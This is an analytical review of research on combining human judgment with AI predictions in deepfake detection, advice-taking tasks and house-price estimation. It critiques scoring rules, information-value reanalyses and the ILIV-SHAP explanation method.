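The videos came from the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a 2019–2020 contest in which 2,116 teams competed to build the best detector. Each video lasts ten seconds and shows an unknown actor saying something uncontroversial, so viewers must judge mainly by the picture. Groh and colleagues drew 50 videos at random, 25 real and 25 fake, from the 4,000 that the organisers had held back for testing. Their AI was the winning entry, which examines faces in a sample of still frames and was right on 65% of the 4,000 videos.

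The study had 15,016 participants in two experiments. In the first, 5,524 people who had found the website on their own saw a real video next to its fake counterpart and tried to pick the fake. They never saw the AI's predictions. The second experiment had 9,492 participants. Of these, 304 were paid participants recruited through Prolific, and nearly all of them watched 20 videos each. The rest were visitors to the website, who could stop whenever they liked.

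In the second experiment, participants watched one video at a time and knew that half were fake. They rated each video with a slider that started in the middle and ranged from complete confidence that the video was real to complete confidence that it was fake. The website then showed the AI's estimated probability that the video was fake, and participants could move the slider again.

Groh and colleagues also tested whether people use the brain's specialised processing of faces to detect deepfakes. They turned some videos upside down, misaligned the halves of the face in others, and put a black bar over the eyes in others. Each change lowered recruited participants' accuracy by between 4 and 6 percentage points, but only turning the videos upside down made the AI less accurate.

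### Better together, but only on average

| Who decides | Correct on the 50 videos |
|---|---|
| Prolific recruits, before seeing the AI's estimate | 66% |
| Prolific recruits, after seeing it | 73% |
| Website visitors, before seeing it | 69% |
| AI alone | 80% |
| Average of recruits' first answers to each video | 76% |
| Average of visitors' first answers to each video | 80% |

According to the abstract of the version published in 2022, participants with access to the AI's prediction were more accurate than either participants or the AI alone. This is true only when their answers are averaged. When Groh and colleagues averaged the recruits' revised answers to each video, the result separated real videos from fakes better than the AI or the average of the first answers did, at every cutoff between "real" and "fake". Individual recruits were right 73% of the time after seeing the AI's prediction,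 while the AI was right 80% of the time, so individuals fell short of the 2024 reliance framework's better-of-two baseline.

They could have beaten it quite easily. Groh and colleagues list the AI's prediction and the average human answer for every video, and the list shows that the AI's ten failures were of two kinds. It gave the wrong verdict on three videos and a probability of exactly 50% on the other seven. On those seven, recruits put an average of about 70% on the right answer. Suppose a participant had adopted the AI's verdict whenever there was one and kept their own answer when the AI gave 50%. They would have been right on roughly 90% of the videos:

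0.80 + 0.14 × 0.70 = 0.90

Participants mostly kept their first answers. They changed their confidence in 24% of trials and switched between right and wrong answers in 12%. The typical participant spent 22 seconds on a first answer and three seconds reconsidering it. But nobody could have known that the AI would do so well on these 50 videos, since it was only 65% accurate on the full set.

Revising their answers made participants 10.4% more accurate on average on the 40 videos the AI got right, but 2.7% less accurate on the ten it got wrong. Accuracy fell much more on two additional deepfakes, of Kim Jong-un and Vladimir Putin, which Groh and colleagues left out of the main analysis. Those fakes altered the lips to match new words, whereas the AI had trained on face swaps, and it put the probability that they were fake at only 2% and 8%, respectively. After participants saw the prediction,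 the share who recognised the video as fake fell from 56% to 34% for Kim and from 70% to 55% for Putin.

Groh and colleagues concluded that the AI was not ready to replace people and that a poorly designed decision aid could make people worse at the task.

### Why the reanalyses changed the score

Groh and colleagues scored each answer by the confidence the participant assigned to the correct option. A participant who was 82% confident got 0.82 if right and 0.18 if wrong. This scoring rewards overstating confidence. Someone who is 60% sure that a video is fake has an expected score of 0.52 if they report 60% (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), but 0.60 if they report 100%.

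The two reanalyses are *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2024) and a 2025 paper by Guo and colleagues on information complementarities. Both use the quadratic score from the re-arrest study, 1 − (a − s)², where s is 1 for a fake and a is the stated probability of a fake. People maximize their expected score by stating the probability they believe. For example, someone who believes a video is 60% likely to be fake expects 0.76 for saying 60% and 0.60 for saying it is certainly fake.

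Because half the videos are fake, the no-information baseline is 0.75. Guo and colleagues (2025) mistakenly describe this as the score of a random guess. Someone who tossed a coin and answered 0% or 100% accordingly would average 0.5, scoring 1 half the time and 0 the other half. A participant who never moves the slider scores 0.75. The error doesn't affect the results, since the calculation uses the right number, but it makes the baseline sound much easier to beat than it is.

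The same paper reports 5,524 participants recruited through Prolific. But that is the number of participants in the first experiment, who found the website themselves and never saw the AI's predictions. The reanalysis uses two rounds of answers, which can only come from the second experiment. It isn't clear whether it used the 304 recruits or all 9,492 people, though the choice probably matters little because the two groups were similarly accurate.

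### Where the 65%, 15% and 30% come from

Guo and colleagues calculated the maximum value of information for a rational agent that had seven facts about each video, which Groh's team had labelled by hand, along with the AI's prediction and a participant's first and revised answers. They then measured how much of that value the agent could get from the prediction or either answer alone. The AI's predictions gave about 65% of it, people's first answers about 15%, and their revised answers about 30%.

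The AI's 65% share of the information applies to the 50 sampled videos, on which the AI was right 80% of the time. The share is unrelated to the AI's accuracy on the 4,000 contest videos, which was also 65%. The AI's accuracy on the sample was about two standard errors higher than expected from a random draw of 50, so its predictions would have carried much less of the information on a more typical sample.

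Nor does a 15% share mean that people were nearly guessing. Suppose half the videos are fake, and someone's yes/no verdicts are right with probability q on real and fake videos alike. A rational agent who hears only the verdict states a probability of q for it, and expects a score of 1 − q(1 − q). This exceeds the baseline of 0.75 by (q − 0.5)². A perfect score exceeds it by 0.25, so the verdict's share of the value is:

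(q − 0.5)² / 0.25 = (2q − 1)²

Squaring makes modest accuracy look tiny:

| Signal | Accuracy | Share from the verdict alone | Reported share |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's first answers | 66% | 10% | about 15% |
| People's revised answers | 73% | 21% | about 30% |
| AI's predictions | 80% | 36% | about 65% |

The accuracies are for the Prolific recruits, and the shares are calculated assuming that the ceiling is a perfect score. Most of the remaining difference presumably comes from the AI's confidence, which the agent also sees. That confidence was very informative. On 31 of the 50 videos, the AI gave the right answer a probability of at least 89%, and it never gave a wrong answer more than 77%.

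People's confidence was less helpful, and the agent, which adjusts for overconfidence, makes better use of it than they did. The averages and regression errors in Groh and colleagues' paper imply that recruits put about 0.655 on the truth on average, with a variance of about 0.14 between answers. Their own average quadratic score was therefore roughly:

1 − [(1 − 0.655)² + 0.14] = 0.74

Scored as stated, the typical participant's answers did no better than leaving the slider in the middle. The answers contained real information, but participants overstated it enough to cancel the benefit. The quadratic score heavily penalizes such overconfidence, and participants did not know their answers would be scored this way.

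The 15% is also the value of one person's answer. The average of all recruits' first answers to a video, taken at face value, scores about 0.85, which is 42% of the way from 0.75 to a perfect score. The reanalyses therefore don't contradict Groh and colleagues' finding that a crowd roughly matches the AI. They also find that the answer of a person judging alone, as a moderator usually does, is worth far less than the AI's was on these videos.

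More recent detectors don't necessarily keep that lead. In a study described by the University of Florida (2026), AI programs were up to 97% accurate on still pictures of faces, while people did no better than chance. On videos, the programs performed at chance and people were right about two-thirds of the time. By the formula above, a person's verdict on those videos would have about 11% of the possible value, and the programs' verdicts would have none. The ratio of 65 to 15 comes from one 2020 detector and a favourable set of videos.

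### Sharing the credit among seven features

Groh's team labelled each video by whether it was grainy, blurry or very dark, and whether it contained a flickering face, two people, a floating distraction (an object added to confuse detectors) or a person with dark skin. The reanalyses calculate each label's human-complementary value, which is high if people's answers make poor use of what the label reveals. They also calculate this value for the AI's predictions and for people's revised answers.

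Adding one label at a time can miss information that is useful only in combination. Guo, Hartline and colleagues illustrate this with two random bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a state that is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they match (the XOR function). Someone who sees only one bit still has a fifty-fifty chance of guessing the state, so either bit alone adds nothing to the quadratic score of 0.75. Someone who sees both bits knows the state, which adds 0.25 to the score.

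The *Shapley value*, an idea from game theory for dividing a joint payoff fairly, handles this by adding the signals in every possible order and averaging what each contributes when its turn comes. If the first bit comes first, it contributes 0 and the second contributes 0.25. In the other order, the contributions swap. Each bit therefore gets a credit of 0.125, and the credits add up to the value of the pair. For the videos, the value of a feature i is:

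φᵢ = average over all orders of [R(A, V, i) − R(A, V)]

Here A is the set of answers under study and V is the set of features that come before i in a given order. Seven features can be ordered in 5,040 ways, but V can be only 64 different combinations of the other six, so the calculation is short.

Guo and colleagues (2025) also describe a faster method for larger problems. It picks the most valuable signal first, then repeatedly adds the signal that contributes most to those already chosen. For the two bits, this method would give one all the credit and the other none. Guo and colleagues report no clear cases of signals that depend on each other in this way in their own tasks.

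### A flickering face

In the 2024 reanalysis, most of the seven labels added less to the AI's predictions than to people's answers, so the AI's predictions generally reflected the features better. The label for flickering faces added the least of any label to the AI's predictions and the most to people's answers.

Groh and colleagues had described both people and the AI as quite good at detecting flicker. In their data, a flickering face raised recruits' accuracy at spotting a deepfake by 24.2 percentage points and the AI's by 16.9. The two accounts are compatible, because people can use a cue and still not use it nearly enough. If flickering faces appeared in 40% of fakes and in no real video, an agent who saw flicker would be certain that the video was fake, and one who saw none would put the probability at 37.5%. Knowing only whether a face flickers would raise the agent's score from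 0.75 to about 0.81, a quarter of the greatest possible gain. A viewer who notices the flicker and moves the slider to 75% has used the cue but lost a good part of its value.

The instructions may have encouraged this caution. The contest organisers had added moving shapes and faces to some videos to mislead detectors. Groh and colleagues therefore told participants that such distractions didn't necessarily indicate a deepfake, and showed them several examples, including flickering faces. A participant who followed this advice might well have discounted a flicker that was a genuine sign of manipulation. In that case, some of the information went unused because of the wording of the task rather than a limit of human vision, and clarifying the instructions might recover it with less effort than building any new interface.

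Another experiment suggests that people and detectors use different cues. *Interpretable facial dynamics as behavioral and perceptual traces of deepfakes* (2026) compared people with a model that uses measurements of how faces move. It reported that human accuracy did not vary with the model's two most diagnostic features. Eight features were important for detecting fakes and 34 for predicting people's answers, and only four were in both sets. But people were right only 50.5% of the time, so there was hardly any human skill to explain.

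### Dark skin

By contrast, the label for dark skin added more to the AI's predictions than any other label did, and more than it added to people's answers. Guo, Hartline and colleagues infer that people used this information more than the AI did, and rank it as the second most important feature for people. They also observe that the AI relied less on sensitive information.

Guo and colleagues (2025) warn that a low value doesn't prove that people used the signal, because they may have had other, equivalent information. A viewer who never considered skin colour could produce the same result by responding to lighting or contrast.

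The label might also help the agent judge when the AI is less reliable, rather than which videos are fake. Groh and colleagues found that the AI was 11.8% less accurate on videos with a dark-skinned person, though the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.187). An agent who knows this can score better by trusting the AI's confident predictions a little less on those videos. The large value of the label would then reflect a weakness in the AI's accuracy rather than indifference to skin colour. People were also less accurate on these videos, by 8.8% (p < 0.001).

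The evidence is also limited, because only 12 of the 50 videos showed someone with dark skin. Skin colour presumably has no general connection with whether a video is fake, but a set of 12 could easily have uneven numbers of real and fake videos by chance. An agent who learns from the same 12 videos would treat that imbalance as information.

The number of people in a video provides a better case for combining human judgment with the AI's, though the reanalyses hardly discuss it. When a video contained two people, the AI was 21.8% less accurate at recognising real videos, while recruits were 7.6% more accurate overall. An interface could warn users about this weakness in the AI.

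### What changed after people saw the prediction

Seeing the AI's prediction did little to change which features people left unused. The flickering-face label added slightly less to people's revised answers than to their first ones, but still far more than it added to the AI's predictions. The value of the dark-skin label did not change significantly, and the 2025 paper reports that the other labels' values also stayed about the same.

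Guo and colleagues (2025) take this as confirmation that people simply rely on the AI's predictions without processing the information in them. It is plausible that people didn't process the information, since they spent three seconds on the revision and could hardly have looked for flicker again. But the data fit poorly with the claim that they simply relied on the predictions. If they had, their revised answers would have carried close to 65% of the value instead of 30%, and the flicker label would have added almost nothing. In three-quarters of trials, they didn't move the slider at all. On the 50 main videos, their greater failing was ignoring good advice.

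The AI's percentage, which was already on the screen, reflected the information in the flicker, so participants could benefit from that information without seeing the flicker themselves. A remedy therefore needed to give them a reason to believe the AI's confident predictions.

### Seven labels and a whole video

The seven yes/no labels leave out much of what a video contains, such as glare on a pair of glasses or a mouth that doesn't quite fit the words. In principle, such omissions make the ceiling too low, so people may have left more information unused than the reanalyses measured. In the experiment, splitting the face or covering the eyes made people less accurate, so they must normally get something from the whole face that no label describes. As in the two-bit example, a label could also look worthless only because nobody recorded the cue that must be combined with it. Guo, Hartline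 and colleagues acknowledge that their method accounts only for combinations of observed signals.

For the total, though, the published figures suggest that the ceiling was high. A rational agent can always take the AI's percentages at face value, and on the 50 videos these score 0.913, which is 0.163 above the baseline. If that gain is at most 65% of the full value, the full value must be at least 0.25, which puts the ceiling at a perfect score. Including the four videos of political leaders (two real and two fake), on which the AI did badly, would lower the estimated ceiling to about 0.95.

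This high ceiling is probably partly due to overfitting. The AI's percentages, rounded to whole numbers, are enough to separate real from fake for all 50 videos except the seven at 50%. With seven labels and two human answers as well, an agent could identify almost every video individually. As with the 20 LSAT questions, holding back some participants' answers for testing wouldn't prevent this. Preventing it would require holding back whole videos, and 50 is a small number to split between fitting and testing.

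The three percentages are therefore best read as shares of near-perfect detection, which may be more than any viewer could achieve in ten seconds. A lower, more realistic ceiling would raise all three without changing their order. The omitted cues matter more for the feature results, because that analysis can identify unused information only in features that someone labeled.

### A case for explanations that the data can't settle

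Participants in this experiment saw only a percentage, with no explanation of how the AI had arrived at it, so the results concern predictions alone. Guo, Hartline and colleagues nevertheless infer that people may need explanations, and suggest designing them to draw attention to features that the AI's predictions reflect well and people's answers reflect poorly, such as a flickering face. In the 2025 paper, the group turned this idea into a new explanation method. Groh and colleagues had also called for more explainable AI, but they meant something closer to a track record, showing users how people and the AI perform on, for example, blurry videos or videos unlike those in the AI's training data.

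Explanations can help only if people have left information unused. The reanalyses show that they did, but not that pointing out a flicker would have made people use it. A participant might already have seen the flicker and dismissed it as a distraction. On the Kim and Putin videos, an explanation could have made a wrong, high-confidence prediction even more persuasive.

A track record addresses the problem more directly, because people lacked a way of knowing when to defer to the AI. Researchers could compare the two ideas using the same 50 videos and the same slider, showing one group a marked flicker and telling another how often the AI is right when it is at least 90% confident. If both groups improved equally, the extra accuracy would probably have come from greater deference, as most of it did with the hotel reviews. The seven videos on which the AI gave exactly 50% would be the most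 revealing, because they offer no verdict to defer to and any improvement would have to come from looking at the video more carefully.

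## Taking an AI's confidence as advice on four simple tasks

If people can use the information an AI adds to their own, they should improve most on tasks where it adds most. Guo and colleagues (2025) checked this in an appendix with a four-task experiment. They report that the advice's human-complementary value predicts how much people improve. This value is what an ideal agent would gain from the advice on top of people's own answers. Four tasks are too few to establish that relationship, and most of the reported values look too high for advice of this quality.

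### Advice from about fifty people, labelled as AI

The data come from Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2021), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, who wanted to know whether people treat the same advice differently depending on its source. Participants judged 32 cases of one kind:

- **Art:** which of two periods a painting comes from
- **Cities:** which of two large US cities a photo shows, with major landmarks excluded
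- **Sarcasm:** whether a Reddit post is sarcastic
- **Census:** whether someone earns at least $50,000 a year, given their state, age, education, marital status, gender and race

Participants answered on a slider that ran from certainty in one option to certainty in the other. They then saw advice on the same scale, next to an icon of a person or a computer, and answered again. They never learned whether they or the advice had been right.

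The researchers based the advice for each case on the average answer of about 50 people who had judged it earlier without help, not on an AI's output. For each participant, they left this average unchanged half the time, moved it towards the right answer by 20% of the slider's width a quarter of the time, and moved it away by the same amount the remaining quarter. They told participants in the main study that the advice was 80% accurate.

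| Task | Unaided accuracy | Advice accuracy | Gain in points, "human" advice | Gain in points, "AI" advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 65.7% | 76.6% | 7.1 | 11.8 |
| Cities | 72.1% | 80.5% | 3.7 | 6.2 |
| Sarcasm | 72.9% | 78.9% | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Census | 70.4% | 73.4% | 2.4 | 3.5 |

Vodrahalli and colleagues concluded that people first decide whether to use advice, and then how far to adjust their answer. Whether the advice was labeled as coming from an "AI" or from "humans" affected only the first decision. On art, participants moved the slider in 52% of cases with the "AI" label and 46% with the "humans" label. On sarcasm, the figures were 34% and 40%, respectively. This matched participants' expectation that an AI would beat the average person on every task except sarcasm.

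The researchers did use a real model in a fifth task, where 37 dermatologists decided whether to biopsy a skin lesion. The model was right 83% of the time, and the dermatologists' accuracy rose from about 68% to 74% under either label. Guo and colleagues left this task out and described the advice in the other four as a classifier's confidence.

For a rational agent, only the link between the number and the truth matters, so the true source makes no difference. The source does matter for generalising the result, because an average of 50 people tends to be wrong where another person is wrong too, whereas a model trained on other data may make quite different mistakes.

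### The reanalysis

The main study had 436 participants. With follow-ups that were run in the UK and Asia or made different claims about the advice's accuracy, the public dataset has 1,088 participants and 34,783 predictions. Guo and colleagues describe this full dataset and score it by squared error, which is one minus the quadratic score they used for the deepfake videos.

| Task | Complementary value of the advice | Error before | Error after | Drop in error | Drop as share of complementary value |
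|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 0.177 | 0.243 | 0.185 | 0.058 | 33% |
| Cities | 0.092 | 0.196 | 0.162 | 0.034 | 37% |
| Sarcasm | 0.163 | 0.214 | 0.177 | 0.037 | 23% |
| Census | 0.115 | 0.200 | 0.186 | 0.014 | 12% |

Someone who leaves the slider in the middle has an error of 0.25. On the art task, unaided participants chose the right period about two times in three, but their error was barely below 0.25, so they must have been badly overconfident.

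The pay encouraged this because, like the original score in the deepfake experiment, it rewarded overstated confidence. The bonus depended on a participant's average score on a scale from −1 (certain and wrong) to 1 (certain and right), and an average below 0.3 earned no bonus. A participant who is 70% sure every time and sets the slider to match can expect an average of 0.16, which earns no bonus. Pushing the slider all the way toward the answer they favor raises the expected average to 0.40, but also raises the expected squared error from 0.21 to 0.30. The errors in the table therefore reflect both what participants knew and how they responded to the bonus.

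### Does complementary value predict improvement?

Art and sarcasm have the highest complementary values and the largest drops in error. The complementary value is higher for census than for cities, but people improved more than twice as much on cities. Of the 24 possible orders of four tasks, four match the order predicted by complementary value at least this well, so chance would produce such a match one time in six. The correlation between the two columns is 0.69, which is far from significant with only four points (p ≈ 0.3).

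Simpler measures predict the drop in error at least as well as complementary value does. People's unaided error puts the four tasks in the same order as complementary value, so these data can't show whether error fell more on some tasks because the advice had more to add or because people were worse to begin with. The advice's accuracy minus people's own correlates with the drop in error at 0.93. This doesn't make that difference a good predictor in general, since it is easy to find something that fits four points after seeing them.

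The tasks also differed in their participants and instructions. The UK and Asian follow-ups covered only art and sarcasm, and only participants in the art task were told that the advice was 65% or 95% accurate. If the reanalysis pooled everyone, as its description suggests, some of the variation between tasks may come from these differences.

The labels give a cleaner comparison, because random assignment kept everything else the same. The advice on art was equally informative whether it was labeled "human" or "AI", so its complementary value was the same. Yet the "AI" label added 4.7 points of accuracy, more than the entire gain on sarcasm or census. People's willingness to use the advice can therefore matter as much as the differences between tasks.

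In the same paper, Guo and colleagues ran a controlled test in which people estimated house prices with one of two AIs that were about equally accurate. One AI had much more complementary information than the other, but across all conditions, participants' improvement did not differ significantly between the two (p = 0.555).

### An ideal agent that may have memorised the cases

The complementary values can be checked against the quality of the advice. Subtracting each value from people's unaided error gives an upper limit on the error an ideal agent would still make after seeing both the person's answer and the advice. It is an upper limit because complementary value is measured from the best possible use of people's answers, which is at least as good as the answers themselves.

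An agent that gives its preferred answer a probability p has an expected squared error of p(1 − p). Since p is at least one half, this is at least half the agent's chance of being wrong. The agent's error rate is therefore at most twice its squared error, which gives a minimum accuracy:

| Task | Error left, at most | Ideal agent's accuracy, at least | Advice accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 0.066 | 87% | 76.6% |
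| Cities | 0.104 | 79% | 80.5% |
| Sarcasm | 0.051 | 90% | 78.9% |
| Census | 0.085 | 83% | 73.4% |

Only the figure for cities looks easy to reach. On the other tasks, adding one person's answer to the average of about 50 others would have to raise accuracy by roughly ten points. Confidence helps the agent decide whether to trust the person or the average, but such a large gain is hard to believe when the extra person makes much the same mistakes as the other 50.

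Overfitting would explain it, as it may for the deepfake videos. Each task had 32 cases, and the advice on each case had only three possible values, so a flexible enough model could memorise the answer for each of the at most 96 advice values. Each case had about 270 predictions on average, so only a test that held back whole cases would prevent this.

Guo and colleagues do not say which predictive model they used here or how they split the data. Their sensitivity check on chest X-rays shows that the choice of model matters, since three types of model gave values of 0.076, 0.086 and 0.108 for the same information. The gap between cities and census is no bigger than the spread among those values. The published intervals are much narrower (0.175 to 0.180 for art), but they don't reflect the uncertainty from having so few cases. With 32 cases, the standard error of the advice's accuracy is about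 seven points, which is most of the difference between the best and worst advice.

Memorisation might also have caused the swap between cities and census. The census advice was the least accurate, only three points better than people alone, so it is odd that it had more to add than the advice on cities. But the census cases also varied most in difficulty, and most people got some of them wrong. If the advice is 85% confident of a high income on one such case, an agent that has memorised the case learns to treat "85%" as a sign of a *low* income. The agent gains a lot from this rule, which would fail on new cases. A better estimate might put census below cities and restore the predicted order, so the swap is weak evidence against the claim, which the rest of the table supports only weakly.

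### Why the captured shares are only rough

The last column of the reanalysis table seems to say that people captured between an eighth and just over a third of what the advice could add. Apart from any overfitting, the two quantities start from different baselines. Complementary value starts from people's first answers after an ideal agent has corrected them for overconfidence, while the drop in error compares people's answers exactly as they gave them. (The 15% and 30% for deepfakes don't have this problem, because there the agent corrected both rounds of answers.)

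On art, for example, people's own error was 0.243. An agent told only which option a person favoured, and that such choices are right 65.7% of the time, would have an error of 0.225 (0.657 × 0.343). People could therefore have removed about 0.018 of their error, nearly a third of the drop they achieved, just by being less sure of themselves. This kind of improvement counts towards the drop but not towards complementary value. Continued overconfidence has the opposite effect, because someone can take in the advice and then lose the benefit by being too sure of the result.

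Participants can be compared with someone who ignored the case and always gave the side the advice favoured an 80% chance of being right, the accuracy the researchers had announced. That person's error would be 0.04 when the advice was right and 0.64 when it was wrong.

| Task | Always 80% for the advised answer | Participants with advice |
|---|---|---|
| Art | 0.180 | 0.185 |
| Cities | 0.157 | 0.162 |
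| Sarcasm | 0.167 | 0.177 |
| Census | 0.200 | 0.186 |

People who saw both the case and the advice's confidence did slightly worse than this rule on three tasks and slightly better on census. So they left useful information unused. But the rule doesn't rely on any hidden pattern in the cases, and its error is far higher than the ideal agent's 0.05 to 0.10. We would need a better upper bound on performance to know how much better a person could realistically do.

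### Advice that people can't use sensibly

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez had already analysed the same data with a different theory in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023). They kept only the 471 US participants who heard that the advice was 80% accurate, which removes the differences in country and instructions. They then measured how well people's confidence separated true "yes" cases from "no" cases, on a scale where guessing scores 50%. On the art task, people scored 72.7% alone and 82.0% with advice, while the advice itself scored 86.7%. People with advice scored higher than the advice alone only on the cities task.

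A sensible person becomes more inclined to say "yes" when the advice leans further towards "yes", and participants did this at every level of their own confidence. This works well only if "yes" really is more likely when both the person and the advice lean further towards it. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez base their explanation on this condition, which they call *alignment*. They prove that it can fail even when the advice is perfectly calibrated, meaning that it is right 70% of the time when it states 70%. Calibration is an average over everyone who sees the advice, and among people who hold a particular opinion of their own, "yes" may become less likely as the advice leans further towards it. In that case, no decision rule that follows the advice in this way makes the best use of it.

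By their measure, misalignment was lowest on cities, followed by art, sarcasm and census. The captured share fell in the same order, from 37% on cities to 33% on art, 23% on sarcasm and 12% on census. This suggests that complementary value sets how much people could gain, and alignment determines how much of that they achieve.

However, the match may partly result from how the two quantities are measured. Cases on which most people are confidently wrong make the advice look misaligned. They also inflate the ideal agent's score if it has memorised them, which lowers the share that people appear to capture. A few difficult census cases could therefore produce both results. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez also urge caution, because they compared different tasks and did not vary alignment within a single task.

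In a later experiment, three of the original researchers changed the advice within each task. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, trained a model to predict how people respond to advice and used it to adjust the confidence that an AI displayed. Making the AI look more confident than it was could improve people's final answers. As long as different confidence levels stay different, such an adjustment adds no information and leaves complementary value unchanged. A forecast based on that value alone would therefore have predicted no improvement.

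## New explanations built from the information people had missed

The reanalyses suggest that people often leave useful information unused. If so, an explanation that points to this information should improve their decisions more than one that only describes how the AI reached its answer. Guo and colleagues (2025) designed such an explanation, called ILIV-SHAP, and tested it in an experiment on house prices. It helped people who worked with one AI and seems to have hindered people who worked with another. Averaged over the two AIs, it made almost no difference.

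### From SHAP to ILIV-SHAP

SHAP divides a prediction among the features of a case. Suppose an AI predicts house prices from floor area and age. Its average prediction is $180,000, but it predicts $220,000 for a particular house that is large and new. SHAP has to divide the extra $40,000 between the two features. To do this, it works out what the AI would predict on average if it knew only some of them:

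| Features known | AI's average prediction |
|---|---|
| Neither | $180,000 |
| Floor area | $200,000 |
| Age | $190,000 |
| Both | $220,000 |

If floor area comes first, it adds $20,000 and age adds the other $20,000. If age comes first, it adds $10,000 and floor area adds $30,000. Like the Shapley values for the deepfake videos, SHAP averages over the possible orders, so floor area gets $25,000 and age gets $15,000.

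These scores describe only the AI's prediction. A feature with a large score may not have made the prediction more accurate, or people may have already taken it into account.

ILIV-SHAP averages in the same way but divides up something else. ILIV stands for instance-level information value. It is what a rational agent who already has people's answers would gain from also hearing the AI's prediction, on the cases where the AI makes that particular prediction. To share this gain among the features, the method gives the agent a partial prediction, such as the $200,000 based on floor area alone, and the agent treats it as the AI's real prediction. A feature's credit is the average improvement in the agent's score when the partial prediction takes that feature into account:

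φᵢ = average over all orders of [W(S with i) − W(S)]

Here S is the set of features that come before i, and W(S) is what the agent gains from the partial prediction based on S when it already has people's answers.

The two methods can give very different results. Guo and colleagues also applied both to predictions of re-arrest. For one defendant, having a single prior charge lowered the AI's prediction by 0.139, the second-largest effect of any feature, but added only about 0.007 to the information value. A user who saw only the SHAP score might have spent time on a feature that hardly made the prediction more useful.

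However, ILIV-SHAP is limited in identifying which features people missed, because its agent learns about the features only through a single number, the AI's prediction. In the house example, suppose the agent adopts whatever the AI predicts. Its answer is $40,000 away from the AI's full prediction when it has neither feature, $20,000 away when it has only floor area, and $30,000 away when it has only age. If the score is squared error in thousands of dollars, the agent loses 1,600, 400 and 900 points in these cases. Averaging over the two orders in which the features can be added gives floor area a credit of 1,050 and age a credit of 550.

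If the agent instead takes the midpoint between the AI's prediction and the person's answer, a wrong partial prediction moves its estimate half as far. Every loss therefore falls to a quarter of its previous size, and the credits fall to 262.5 and 137.5. Floor area still gets nearly twice as much credit as age. The ratio would be the same for any fixed weighting, even if people had judged floor area perfectly and ignored age. In this example, people's answers affect the size of the credits but not their ranking. The ranking can reflect what people missed only if the agent combines the two sources in a more complex way, such as giving the AI more weight when it disagrees with people about expensive houses.

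### Two AIs and two disguised features

Guo and colleagues recruited 421 people in the US through Prolific. Each participant estimated the prices of 12 houses in Ames, Iowa, from six features, and then revised the estimates after seeing an AI's predictions. Participants earned $3 plus a bonus of up to $3 that shrank as their mean squared error grew. The bonus gave them little reason to study the AI's advice closely, because cutting a typical error from $40,000 to $35,000 in the second round would have earned them about six cents.

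Four of the features were easy to understand: the year of construction, living area, garage capacity and number of fireplaces. The researchers disguised the other two, the year of remodelling and a rating of the materials and finish. They labelled these "Feature X" and "Feature Y" and changed the scales, so a participant might read that a house had an X of 420 and a Y of 140.

One AI learned from all six features with noise added, and the other learned only from the four that people could understand. The two were about equally accurate, but the first had more human-complementary value because it used information that participants could hardly interpret.

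For each AI, one group saw only the prediction. A second group also saw a table of SHAP scores in dollars, which might show that Feature Y had added $31,700 to a predicted price of $286,100. A third group saw the same kind of table with the features ranked by ILIV-SHAP. Features above a threshold were highlighted, with a note that the AI got a significant amount of human-complementary information from them. The researchers calculated the rankings from the answers of other people they had recruited earlier, so the highlighting reflected what people in general had missed rather than what the individual participant had.

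In a published screenshot, Feature Y ranks first although it lowered the AI's prediction by only $6,200. The number of fireplaces, which lowered it by $13,300, ranks second. So the ranking did differ from SHAP's in practice. But Feature X ranks fifth, below three features that anyone could understand.

When they preregistered the study, the researchers predicted that people would do better with the more complementary AI and that the new explanation would help them use it.

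### A benefit with one AI and a loss with the other

The results are in percentage points of error. Someone who guesses $160,000 for a house that sold for $200,000 is off by 20%, and a 7-point reduction would bring the error to 13%.

| Shown with the AI's prediction | Fall in error, more complementary AI | Fall in error, less complementary AI | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 5.96 | 6.33 | 6.15 |
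| SHAP | 5.88 | 6.22 | 6.05 |
| SHAP with ILIV-SHAP | 6.94 | 5.31 | 6.13 |

With the more complementary AI, the new explanation did better than SHAP alone (p = 0.002) and no explanation (p = 0.010), after correction for multiple comparisons. The advantage was about one percentage point in both cases, or $2,000 on a $200,000 house. Most of the improvement came from seeing the AI's prediction itself.

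The hypothesis about the two AIs had less support. Guo and colleagues write in their introduction that the AI with more complementary information led to greater improvement, but the overall difference was only about 0.3 points and far from significant (p = 0.555). Without the new explanation, people improved slightly less with the more complementary AI. They improved more with it only if they saw the new explanation (p < 0.001), and more than half of that gap came from people doing worse with the other AI when they saw the explanation than when they didn't.

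With the less complementary AI, people who saw ILIV-SHAP improved by 0.91 points less than those who saw SHAP and by 1.02 points less than those who saw no explanation. These differences are about as large as the gains with the more complementary AI, but they have no published p-value. A designer who added ILIV-SHAP without first measuring how much the AI could add might make people's estimates worse.

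The p-values are also too low, because the tests treat each participant's 12 houses as independent observations. Some people follow an AI readily and others hardly at all, so one person's 12 improvements are likely to be similar. With a correlation of only 0.1 between them, the standard errors should be about 45% larger (√(1 + 11 × 0.1) = 1.45). Assuming the correction was for four comparisons, the p-values of 0.002 and 0.010 would rise to about 0.07 and 0.15.

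An earlier version of the paper, also based on 421 participants, gives noticeably different estimates, with 95% intervals:

| Condition | Earlier estimate | 95% interval | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| More complementary AI, no explanation | 6.50 | 5.86 to 7.14 | 5.96 |
| More complementary AI, SHAP | 5.20 | 4.53 to 5.87 | 5.88 |
| More complementary AI, SHAP with ILIV-SHAP | 7.11 | 6.57 to 7.65 | 6.94 |
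| Less complementary AI, SHAP with ILIV-SHAP | 5.83 | 5.17 to 6.49 | 5.31 |
| More complementary AI, all conditions | 6.27 | 5.91 to 6.63 | 6.26 |
| Less complementary AI, all conditions | 5.65 | 5.26 to 6.05 | 5.95 |

In the earlier version, the intervals for the new explanation and no explanation overlap, and SHAP looks worse than no explanation. The loss with the less complementary AI also disappears. An overall fall of 5.65 points implies the other two groups with that AI fell by about 5.6 points on average, slightly less than the 5.83-point fall with the new explanation.

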